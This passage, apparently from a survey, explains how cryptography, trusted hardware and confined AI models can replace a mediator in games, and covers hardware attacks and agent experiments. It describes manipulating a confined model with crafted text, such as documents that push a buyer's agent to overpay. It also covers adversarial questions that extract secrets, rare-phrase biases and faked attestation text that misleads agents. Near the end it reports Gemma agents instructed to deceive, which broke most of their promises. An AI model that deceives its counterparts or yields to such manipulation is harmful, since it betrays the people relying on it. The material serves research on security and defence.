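Geffner proves that if the Receiver makes its promises first, some equilibrium always gives the players the highest possible total payoff, but other equilibria may be worse than any in the original game. If both players make their promises at the same time, the promises can also create an equilibrium worse than any in the original game. If the Sender goes first, the total payoff is never lower than what the players would get from always taking the best single action, whatever the state, but they may be unable to achieve the most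 efficient outcome.

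## Trusted hardware and confined AI models as mediators

The players can give the mediator's job to a machine that none of them can read or alter, instead of exchanging messages with one another. The ballot box described earlier is a mechanical version, but it requires everyone to meet in person. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor region meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner, and players can use it over a network.

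Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, list three properties that make this possible. Isolation stops other software on the machine from reading or changing the program inside. Protected memory keeps the program's data encrypted and guards them against alteration. Remote attestation lets someone far away check which program is running. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware:

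σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

The nonce is a fresh random number chosen by the person checking, so nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one.

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the best-known TEEs, and some Nvidia graphics processors offer similar protection for AI models. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

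### From the agreed code to a private recommendation

In the game between the Sender and the Receiver, the mediator recommends Y after the report "B" and tosses a coin between X and Y after "A". A TEE can do this as follows:

1. The players agree on a short program that applies this rule once. It contains both players' public keys, so that nobody can impersonate them. Each player computes the program's hash.
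2. A cloud company starts the program in a TEE. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one inside.
3. Each player sends a nonce. The processor signs the program's hash, its new public key and the nonce.
4. The players check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash and nonce with their own.
5. The Sender encrypts "A" with the program's public key. The cloud company passes on the message but cannot read it.
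6. The program decrypts the report, tosses the coin, encrypts "X" for the Receiver, and erases everything.

Trusted hardware or a confined AI model can mediate between two players without oblivious transfer, and among larger groups without an honest majority. Reporting honestly and following the mediator's recommendations remain optimal for the same reasons as with a human mediator.

The machine's owner can still switch it off or hold back messages. If the owner has no stake in the game, the players lose only time. But suppose Column hosts the program that draws recommendations in Chicken. If Column hears C, it can discard Row's recommendation and restart the program until it hears D. Row then always hears C, and Column always gets 5.

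To prevent this, the program can draw only after Row has sent it a message encrypted with the program's current key. A restart creates a new key, so Column would have to ask Row for another message, and Row could respond by daring. Row might then punish Column for a restart caused by an honest failure. Column could also still read its own recommendation and then block Row's, as in the two-player protocols without fairness. The hardware scheme of Choudhuri and colleagues prevents that by releasing results only on proof of publication.

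### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections since autumn 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM defeats SGX and SEV-SNP with a device that cost $50 to build. The attacker needs physical access to the server's motherboard, but KU Leuven (2025) points out that maintenance staff or a government could get that access and leave no trace. A software update cannot easily fix the weakness because it lies in the hardware. WireTap, published in October 2025, also requires physical access. SecurityWeek reports that it extracted SGX's secret attestation key from a machine that still counted as fully trusted.

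TEE.fail, published later that month, affected newer servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker could also run AI models without Nvidia's protections and still pass the attestation check. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

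Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than reading one machine's memory. An attacker with the key can run any program on an unprotected computer and sign a statement that the program is the agreed mediator. The Sender would find the signature valid and send its report to the attacker.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix these physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that they are out of scope for its products, and AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD responds similarly to another report of an attack that requires access to the motherboard.

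Other attacks require control of only the server's software. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026, could let a malicious cloud company read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. AMD treated this as a flaw, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes the company has released or plans to release. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, which can read and change protected memory or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors, and AMD has assigned this vulnerability an official number.

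AMD does not promise to hide every indirect clue to what a program is doing. AMD's *SNPeek* treats the known clues that a malicious host can observe as out of scope, although newer chips hide some of them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies some components only in machine-readable form, which makes its system hard for outsiders to check.

Physical attacks have advanced too. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) combined a cheap device with control of the server to make protected virtual machines use out-of-date data. The attack affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and on TDX it also let them forge attestations.

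Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who trusts a cloud company's staff but worries about hackers. For a mediator it is a serious gap, because whoever hosts the machine can physically access it. If the host is a player, or someone a player can bribe, it may be worth spending $1,000 on equipment to learn a rival's costs. The players therefore need a host with little to gain from cheating.

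They also need to know that they are connected to that host's machine. Attestation shows which software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

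### A model as the trusted party

A TEE can apply any rule that the players can write as a program, but some rules are hard to write down. Suppose two research groups want to know whether they are working on the same question without revealing their projects to each other. The projects are described in ordinary language, and no simple formula can compare the descriptions. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes having an AI model compare them in a "trusted capable model environment."

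The parties agree in advance on the model, its instructions, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may give. If two people want to know who is richer, for example, each enters a whole number, and the model may answer only "first" or "second". Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model keeps no state. It remembers nothing from one use to the next, so it cannot leak one user's data to another or treat someone differently because of an earlier visit.
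- Information flows only along fixed, agreed paths, and the parties can verify that the agreed model, instructions and limits are in force.
- The model is able to do the task and behaves as the parties expect.

They acknowledge that these conditions are only partly achievable today. Their ideal is a model built into a chip, which the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip sits in a cage that blocks radio signals, answers only with a number from 1 to 10, and loses its memory when someone cuts the power.

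In another example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely, but the business does not want to reveal its code. The model reads the code and may output only YES or NO. A landlord could have a model watch camera recordings and report only severe damage. A public model could also inspect private software as part of an attestation, which would give users some assurance about code they are not allowed to read.

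Strict output limits protect the parties even if the model misbehaves. A YES or NO answer reveals at most one bit of information. But 20 such answers can single out one possibility from more than a million, so the parties also have to limit the number of questions.

The table summarises the main differences from secure multiparty computation.

| | Secure multiparty computation | Confined model |
|---|---|---|
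| **Suitable tasks** | Precisely defined functions | Loosely defined tasks with unstructured data |
| **Why the answer is right** | Mathematical proof | The model's ability |
| **Why inputs stay private** | Hard mathematical problems or limits on collusion | Isolation, no stored state and limits on output |
| **Cost depends on** | Size of the computation written as a circuit | Cost of running the model |

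For small, well-defined tasks, cryptography takes less computation and is more reliable. Two companies that want to count the age groups they both target can compare two short lists of zeros and ones with a simple secure computation. The amount of computation rises as the lists grow longer and the comparison more complex, and there may be no practical circuit for open-ended text.

Running the model inside a multiparty computation would avoid having to trust hardware, but it is very slow. Duddu and He cite a system that runs a seven-billion-parameter model this way and takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). In the benchmarks they cite, running a model inside a TEE adds less than 7% overhead compared with running it unprotected.

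A test by Shumailov and colleagues shows why a model should not do work that an ordinary program can do. They generated 1,000 random graphs and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether proposed colourings gave two connected points the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it accepted a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it accepted only 14% of the valid ones. It did better when it wrote a program to do the checking. The model is old, but even a much better one could not improve on a short program, which does this job without errors.

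### Negotiating over a secret invention

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies AI agents in secure hardware to a problem economists associate with Kenneth Arrow. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay.

In their model, an invention is worth ω with the buyer's investment, where ω lies between 0 and 1 and only the seller knows it. The seller can earn α₀ω alone. Without protection, the buyer would take anything the seller revealed, so the seller reveals nothing and there is no sale. With a TEE, the negotiation runs as follows:

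1. Both sides choose whether to delegate to AI agents inside the TEE. If either refuses, there is no sale.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
3. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

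The agents split the gain from trade equally, so the price is

P = α₀ω + (ω − α₀ω)/2 = (1 + α₀)ω/2.

Suppose an invention is worth $800,000 with the buyer's investment and $400,000 without it. With no deal, the seller gets $400,000 and the buyer gets nothing. In the TEE, the buyer pays $600,000 and keeps the remaining $200,000. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents are perfect, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome, and both sides prefer it to no deal.

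The program does more than a mediator in the game-theoretic sense, because it carries out the trade instead of recommending it. It also relies on being able to erase the invention from its memory if the talks fail, which no human negotiator can do.

Zero-knowledge proofs could let the seller prove facts about the invention without revealing it, but the buyer would have to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds, but the item is an elephant. An agent that sees the whole invention can find problems that nobody thought to ask about. Proving a fact can also give away too much, since rivals may benefit just from learning that something is possible.

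To allow for imperfect hardware, Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that any k of them must collude to steal it. Let p be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C the penalty for each if anyone is caught. Stealing does not pay if

(1 − p)ᵏ · ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) · C,

which limits the value they can protect to

Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

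This inequality differs from the one printed in the paper, but it gives the paper's formula for Φ. With a penalty of $1 million and a 20% chance of detection, one provider can protect an invention worth up to $250,000, while five can protect one worth up to $10.3 million. If the chance of detection is 1%, five providers can protect only $258,000. An attack like Battering RAM, which leaves no trace, would bring the limit close to zero. The formula also assumes that breaches are independent, although several providers may use chips with the same flaw.

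A further difficulty is that the agents have to read the invention somewhere. If one machine reassembles it from the shares, an attacker only needs to break into that machine to steal it. If the machines instead compute on the shares, the negotiation becomes a multiparty computation, which is slower.

Agents can also make mistakes. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low, and a cap on the buyer's budget limits overpayment. In one example, the cap raises the error size at which the buyer's expected gain disappears from 0.4 to 0.6. The paper sets the cap at the invention's value, which the buyer does not know beforehand, so the program would have to work out that value during the negotiation.

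### Mistakes, manipulation and bias

A mediator's plan can still work when a model makes random errors. Suppose the Sender describes the state in its own words, and a model misreads the description with probability e. A Receiver who hears X then assigns probability 1 − e to state A. Obeying gives the Receiver an expected payoff of 3(1 − e), and switching to Y gives 2, so the Receiver obeys as long as e is at most 1/3. The Sender still does best by telling the truth. With an error rate of 10%, the Sender's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.425 and the Receiver's from 2.25 to 2.175.

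Manipulation does more damage. If the Sender can find wording that makes the model always recommend X in state A, the plan fails, as it did without the coin.

The players can prevent this by having the model read the description and output only "A" or "B", while an ordinary program tosses the coin and makes the recommendation. Clever wording can then at most make the model output the wrong state. The Sender could have achieved the same by lying, which does not benefit the Sender. If several players submit descriptions, a separate run of the model should read each one, so that one player's text cannot affect how the model reads another's.

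This solution cannot be used when the model has to judge the material itself, as in a negotiation over an invention. The seller's documents might contain text that persuades the buyer's agent to overpay, and then only the budget cap limits the loss.

Attestation shows that the agreed model is running, but not that the model is impartial. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for hidden flaws. The players can check for simple favouritism by swapping their names and running the model again, but they may miss a bias that only a rare phrase triggers. Full attestation also generally requires an open model, whose parameters anyone can inspect. A player can then test millions of inputs on their own computer to find one that manipulates the model.

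### Tests of leakage and disclosure

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind and measured how often it leaked. In one task, three small open models had to answer questions about a document without revealing protected items such as names and places. In adversarial tests, attackers knew the protected items and optimised their questions to extract them. In indirect tests, attackers asked the model to describe the items or spell them out.

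The system has two defences. Extra training makes the model resist such questions, and a second model checks every answer and rewrites any that reveal protected items. The table shows the percentage of answers that leaked something, including by paraphrase.

| Model | Type of question | No defence | After training | With training and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-8B** | Adversarial | 100 | 20 | 3 |
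| | Indirect | 64 | 21 | 2 |
| **gemma-2-9b** | Adversarial | 100 | 12 | 1 |
| | Indirect | 49 | 34 | 5 |
| **OLMo-2-7B** | Adversarial | 59 | 21 | 2 |
| | Indirect | 66 | 19 | 3 |

Secure hardware alone therefore did little to protect the document, because the model's answers revealed the secrets. Training alone was also unreliable. When gemma-2-9b answered questions about a database, training raised its leakage on indirect questions from 67% to 89%, and checking then cut it to 5%.

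The defences hardly affected the quality of answers about the document. But in a task where the parties compared private collections of texts, gemma-2-9b's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1. Answering a question about the document took 2 to 3 seconds, checking the answer took another 9, and rewriting it when necessary took 29 more.

The remaining leakage is probably higher than the table suggests. Duddu and He counted only items that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, so they treat their figures as a lower bound. The model that judged whether answers leaked by paraphrase was also the same type as the model that checked answers during the test, so both may have missed the same leaks. Even at a 3% leak rate, someone who asks 50 such questions has a 78% chance of learning something protected, if leaks are independent.

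When a deal depends on disclosure, too much caution can do as much harm as leakage. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten models as the seller's agent in a negotiation over an invention, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each seller disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
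| It was not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It was in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It was in a TEE, and attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
| It was in a TEE, and attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when attestation failed, but successful attestation had mixed effects. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. On average, an unsupported claim about the trusted execution environment (TEE) increased disclosure far more than the successful attestation that followed.

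None of the agents was in a TEE, and the attestation results were invented, so the agents that stayed cautious were right about their situation. An agent can judge its surroundings only from the text it receives, which an attacker could fake. The inventor can better check the attestation before handing over the secret, and can then instruct the agent to disclose everything.

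## What must still be trusted

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the mediator shifts trust to the channels between players, which must be safe from interception, and in the smallest groups also to a public-key infrastructure (PKI). They argue that people may still find private channels and a PKI more trustworthy and easier to work with than an intermediary.

A PKI operator learns less than a mediator because it never sees a type or a recommendation, but a tapped channel can reveal both. In the four-player secret-sharing example, any two shares reveal a secret. If player 1 can read the messages sent to player 2, it holds two shares of everyone's report, so one tapped line is as harmful as one extra colluder.

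### Assumptions about the world and about behaviour

Psomas and colleagues distinguish cryptographic protocols' assumptions about the state of the world, such as that a mathematical problem is hard or a chip is sealed, from their assumptions about behaviour, such as that most parties are honest. A game theorist cannot simply assume honest behaviour, because an equilibrium is supposed to predict how people behave.

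Their example is a ledger that is secure if most of its miners, who add new blocks of transactions, are honest. Suppose a miner earns 10 for finishing a task quickly and 4 for finishing it slowly, and working quickly costs 8. The timestamps on the ledger determine which reward the miner gets. If they are accurate, the miner does better by working slowly, which leaves 4, than by working quickly, which leaves 10 − 8 = 2. But on some blockchains, miners can manipulate the timestamps, so a miner can work slowly and still get 10. Every miner in this position gains by cheating, so there is no reason to expect an honest majority.

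The limits on k and t are also assumptions about behaviour. The equilibrium gives players a reason to follow the protocol only if no more than k of them collude, and it gives no such reason to a helper who takes a bribe. In Bárány's protocol, Kim and Column can combine their secrets to work out when the group has drawn (C,C). By daring in those cases, Column gains an average of 1/3 per game, or $400 if a unit of payoff is worth $1,200, and could pay Kim up to that amount.

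### AI and the hard problems behind encryption

For many public-key systems, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem. But how hard that problem is remains an open question, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*.

AI models are now testing these assumptions. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while evaluating unreleased models. The companies are withholding the methods and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, had reached a similar assessment three days earlier. On the same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand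 quantum computers.

Neither announcement names the weakened systems. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA's examples of algorithms to check for, which include most elliptic curves (a basis for encryption and signatures with short keys). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance recommended the same larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The companies' later statement confirms new weaknesses exist but does not settle which of them is right. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that the NSA still accepts RSA, which suggests AI has not made progress on factoring large numbers.

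If Valsorda is right, several ways of replacing the mediator are at risk:

- Players can run the two-player protocol with ElGamal encryption on an elliptic curve. A Column who could break the encryption would learn Row's recommendation and gain the same 1/3 as by bribing Kim, while sending only correct messages.
- Bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit curve. Someone who could forge them could steal deposits.
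- Secret sharing does not itself need a hard problem. But players on the internet usually rely on encryption to make their channels private, so an attack on that encryption would expose their shares.

An attacker can also record messages now and decrypt them years later. This cannot change how a finished game was played, but it can reveal the players' types. Some types, such as a medical record, may still be sensitive by then, even if others, such as a firm's old costs, may be worthless.

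The main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The weaknesses the two companies reported do not affect these standards. Separately, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a new quantum attack on the structured lattices that the standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks need many fewer operations and are still far from practical. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them.

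CIRG expects the new attack to improve and recommends combining schemes that depend on different problems. Many channels already do this. Martin reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that ML-KEM protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm.

The new standards can protect private channels and a PKI. But the two-player protocol also needs either ciphertexts that Column can re-randomise or oblivious transfer, and the standards provide neither. Cryptographers can build oblivious transfer from unstructured lattices, but players would need a different protocol to use it.

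### Who makes the keys

A PKI is safer if players generate their own keys and the operator only lists the public ones. If the operator of a three-player PKI instead generates all the secret keys and leaks them to one player, that player can sign messages in the others' names. In the game that rewards disagreement, that player can then profit again by simulating the others.

Even an operator that never sees a secret key could list a false public key under a player's name. Abraham and colleagues note that a trusted preparatory phase in which players can broadcast could replace a PKI. For example, the players could meet once and read out their public keys.

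Some protocols also start from public numbers that someone has to choose. In Torben Pedersen's commitment scheme, the players agree on two numbers, g and h. To commit to a bit b, Row picks a random r and sends gᵇhʳ. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 11, with g = 3 and h = 9. If Row sends 3, it can open the commitment as the bit 0 with r = 3, because 9³ is 3 modulo 11, or as the bit 1 with r = 0.

With large numbers, finding a second way to open a commitment is as hard as finding the power of g that equals h. But anyone who chose h by squaring g already knows that power. If Row did this, it can wait for Column's bit in the coin toss and then open its commitment as whichever bit makes it win. Row then gets 5 every time instead of 3 on average, and every opening looks valid. The players can prevent this by using a hash function to derive h from a public phrase, so that nobody knows the power.

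### The player's own machine

With a mediator, a player's device only has to send a report and display a recommendation. In a cryptographic protocol, it also has to choose random numbers, store keys and check proofs. A poor source of random numbers alone can reveal a secret. In the earlier example with the line 3 + 2x, player 1 held the share 5. If it could predict that the dealer's software would pick a slope of 2, it could subtract 2 from 5 and learn the secret, 3.

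Shared software can also undermine the limits on collusion. If all the players install the same program, its supplier can corrupt them all with a single update. The supplier then has as much power as the mediator the players wanted to avoid. Independently written programs reduce this risk.

Machine-checked proofs can reduce how much players must trust programmers. A proof shows that a program meets a formal specification for every input the specification covers, whereas tests check only some inputs. The players must still trust the processor, the tools that turn the program into machine code, and the specification. For example, a proof that software correctly calculates points on a line does not show that the software picked the slope at random.

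Mathematical proofs have a similar gap. Anthropic published its lattice proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Lean confirms that the proofs establish the formal statements, but someone must check that those statements match the claims in the papers. Martin reports that only AI models have done this so far. A proof about software also cannot show that the problem its encryption relies on is hard to solve, or that the other players are running the software.

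### One person with several identities

All the thresholds are stated in numbers of players, but *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* points out that one person can maintain several identities online. If one person controls two of the four players in the secret-sharing example, that person holds two shares of every secret and can read everyone's type. With a mediator, a second identity would only let that person submit a second report and receive a second recommendation.

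In a group that anyone can join, one person can join under many identities, which also makes the group look larger than it is. Suppose one person adds 50 identities to a group of 100 honest people. Under the rule n > 3k, a group of 150 can tolerate at most 49 colluders, so the 50 identities are just enough to recover every secret. A PKI prevents this only if its operator checks that the keys belong to different people. Requiring a deposit for each identity makes the attack more expensive, but does not stop someone who can afford 50 deposits.

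False identities can also distort a game without breaking any cryptography. The same paper describes an online second-price auction in which the seller inserts a fake bid just below the highest one. If the real bids are 100 and 70, a fake bid of 99 raises the price from 70 to 99. The seller can do this because bids arrive one at a time; if they all arrived at once, the seller would have to guess the highest bid.

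### Agreeing on the rules and the payoffs

Before they start, the players must agree on a protocol and on the equilibrium it should produce. A mediator can settle this by announcing a plan. Without a mediator, Row might propose drawing (D,C) half the time and the other two pairs a quarter of the time each. Both players would be willing to obey, but Row would average 3.75 and Column only 2.75. Column would prefer the reverse, and the players cannot use a protocol to settle this because they have not yet agreed on one.

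The players must also interpret the messages the same way. Suppose they use the equal draw, and Row correctly reads the code 4 as C and 5 as D, but Column reads them the other way round. The three pairs then become (C,D), (C,C) and (D,D). Row averages 1 2/3 and Column averages 3, instead of 3 1/3 each. The players can catch such a mismatch by comparing a hash of the full rules beforehand.

Several of the thresholds also require knowing the players' payoffs. Often only the players can supply this information, and they may have a reason to lie. In the secret-bit game, a player can understate how much it gains from being the only one to learn the secret. The group may then make real rounds so frequent that the player gains by withholding its piece.

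If the group misjudges a self-interested player's motives, that player counts towards t instead of k. Under the rule n > 2k + 3t, a group of six that planned for one self-interested player and one faulty one would then need a seventh member.

### Who could betray the players

Players are more likely to notice a false or missing message than a leak, because a bribed helper or a broken key can leak information without changing any message. In Chicken, the only sign of a leak might be that Column dares in two-thirds of games instead of one-third, which the players could detect only after many games.

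| Approach | What the players trust | Who could betray them | Would they notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human mediator** | Its discretion and impartiality | The mediator | Often not, because a biased draw can look like chance |
| **Bárány's protocol** | Private channels, a reliable record of messages and no collusion | A helper who shares a secret with a player | They would notice a lone liar, but not a leak |
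| **Secret sharing** | Private channels, timely delivery and a limit on collusion | A large enough coalition, or one person with enough identities | They would not notice colluders pooling shares |
| **Two-player cryptography** | Hard problems, sound starting numbers and their own software | The other player, or a software supplier | They would notice if the other player quit, but not if it broke the encryption |
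| **Cryptography with a PKI** | The same, plus the list of keys | The operator of the PKI | They would notice a false key if they compared keys in person |
| **Envelopes and ballot box** | The shuffling machine and everyone's watchfulness | Whoever built the machine | They would see someone open an envelope early, but might miss a rigged shuffle |
| **Ledger with deposits** | Secure signatures and miners who do not censor claims | Miners who take bribes | They would see that a claim was missing, but might be unable to prove why |
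| **Trusted hardware** | The manufacturer, the host and the agreed program | The host, or a thief with an attestation key | Possibly not, because some attacks leave no trace |
| **Confined AI model** | The same, plus the model's ability and impartiality | The model's developer, or a player who manipulates it | They might notice simple favouritism, but not a bias that a rare phrase triggers |

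## Evidence from deployments, laboratory experiments and AI agents

### Secure computation in use

The first large secure computation outside a laboratory set the price of sugar-beet contracts in Denmark in January 2008 (Bogetoft et al., 2009, *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*). About 1,200 farmers wanted to buy or sell the right to deliver beets to Danisco, the country's only sugar-beet processor, without showing Danisco their bids. Each farmer stated how much they would trade at each of about 4,000 possible prices. Their software split these numbers into shares for three servers, one run by Danisco, one by the growers' association and one by the research project that built the system. In about half an hour, the servers found the price at which supply met demand. They spent most of that time decrypting the shares.

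The three servers jointly did the auctioneer's job, and no farmer took part in the computation. Any two servers could have reconstructed every bid by colluding. If the 1,200 farmers had run BGW themselves, the protocol could have withstood 399 colluders. The farmers relied instead on the opposing interests of Danisco and the growers' association. The result was binding, so the auction did not depend on farmers choosing to obey it.

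Many later deployments also use a few appointed servers. In Boston, for example, employers split their payroll figures between a university's server and the organisation studying the pay gap, as Lapets and colleagues reported in 2018. This arrangement can be very fast. Araki and colleagues showed in 2016 that three well-connected servers could process more than seven billion basic logical operations per second if all three followed instructions.

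Computing time and communication rise quickly when the computation is complex and must hide every intermediate step. *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) had up to 17 software agents agree on which issues to include in a deal with limited capacity. The program repeatedly changes one issue at random and usually keeps the change if it raises the agents' total benefit. With 17 agents, 100 such steps took 10,659 seconds, or almost three hours, and required 2.3 terabytes of communication. An earlier design that reveals every provisional deal took 677 seconds and required 71 gigabytes.

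Everything ran on one laptop, so these times include no network delays. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a single one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about five hours. Sakuma and colleagues estimate that the running time grows with roughly the square of the number of agents. Doubling the agents from 8 to 16 would then multiply the time by about 4, but the total of their component timings grew by a factor of 15, mostly because of the time spent generating random numbers. A small game needs far less computation. The four-player draw for Chicken described earlier takes only nine multiplications of shared numbers per attempt, so speed does not prevent players from using it.

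### People with and without a mediator

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested whether people do better with a mediator than by talking directly. Their 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played in pairs for a prize of 100. Each player was either strong or weak, and only that player knew which. If a pair failed to agree on how to divide the prize, they fought and it shrank to 70. A strong player took all 70 from a weak one, while two players of equal strength got 35 each.

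With direct talk, each player told the other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and both then demanded a share. With the computer mediator, they sent these messages to a program whose rule everyone could see. When half the players were strong on average, the rule was:

| Reports | Computer's response |
|---|---|
| **Both weak** | Proposes 50–50 |
| **One strong, one weak** | Proposes 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
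| **Both strong** | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise withdraws and the players fight |

Either player could reject a proposal, which also led to a fight. This mediator is slightly more powerful than one that only recommends actions, because it can start a fight by withdrawing. In a third version, another participant acted as mediator without announcing a rule.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium with computer |
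|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong: weak players who admitted it** | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| **Half of players strong: peaceful outcomes** | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **One-third strong: weak players who admitted it** | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| **One-third strong: peaceful outcomes** | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

People were more honest with the computer than with each other, but they fought just as often. Casella and colleagues' main explanation is that the same rule has several equilibria, and the most peaceful one is fragile.

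Suppose half the players are strong, everyone reports honestly, and a strong player receives a 50–50 proposal. The opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. If the opponent accepts the proposal, rejecting it yields 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, the same as accepting. But if even a few weak players claim to be strong, the opponent is more likely to be weak, and rejecting becomes better.

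Honesty alone does not guarantee the best outcome either. If strong players expect one another to reject 50–50, accepting it makes no difference against a strong opponent and loses 20 against a weak one. There is therefore another equilibrium in which everyone is honest and strong players always reject 50–50, with peace only 9/16 of the time, or about 56%. The observed rate was close to this, at 55%, but the participants were not playing that equilibrium, since many weak players lied and strong players accepted almost 60% of 50–50 proposals.

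This fragility is only part of the explanation. When one-third of players were strong, the best rule did not leave an honest strong player indifferent in this way, yet peace was much rarer than predicted. Casella and colleagues point out that many deviations reduced the deviating players' own payoffs little or not at all but caused more fights.

A protocol that copies a mediator exactly also copies this fragility, however secure the computation is. The best plan for Chicken has the same weakness. If the other player always obeys C but has any chance of chickening out after hearing D, a player who hears C should dare. The plan described earlier that picks (C,C) only a fifth of the time has a slightly lower average payoff, 3.2, but is less fragile. Obeying C remains optimal as long as the other player chickens out after hearing D no more than a quarter of the time.

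In the conflict game, a similar change would lower the highest possible rate of peace from 87.5% to 80%. The computer would always propose 70–30 when one player reports being strong and the other weak, but would propose 50–50 only a fifth of the time when both report being strong. An honest strong player who receives a 50–50 proposal would then know that the opponent also reported being strong, and would have a clear reason to accept as long as lies were rare.

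Casella and colleagues know of only one other experiment on a mediator designed from this theory, by Blume and colleagues in 2019. Only one player in that experiment had private information, as in the game between the Sender and the Receiver. Mediation made messages more truthful and raised payoffs moderately. Participants did not replace the mediator with a protocol in either experiment.

### AI agents that talk before they act

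Language models can follow longer instructions than most people would tolerate, but they do not always play as game theory assumes. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models on four kinds of two-player game, played for ten rounds in 19,200 pairings. One game was Chicken, renamed, with a payoff of 3 instead of 4 when both players choose C. In half the pairings, each agent could send a one-sentence message before every round.

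Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. Two of the models switched more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one action was always better. In Chicken, most pairs of Qwen agents switched together every round and so crashed every second round. Messages reduced switching to 18.9% and raised average payoffs in every game, by 0.4 to 1.0 per agent per round.

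The improvement coincided with more rounds of mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round of Chicken, but fear of later retaliation can sustain it when the game is repeated. The experiment therefore shows that talk can make erratic players more consistent, but it does not show that they reached anything like the mediator's plan. Both agents saw every message and had no encryption for drawing private recommendations.

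Talk can also help a dishonest agent. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) secretly instructed some copies of Gemma 3 to deceive the others. These agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The other agents could retaliate, and talk helped honest agents recover from accidental defections.

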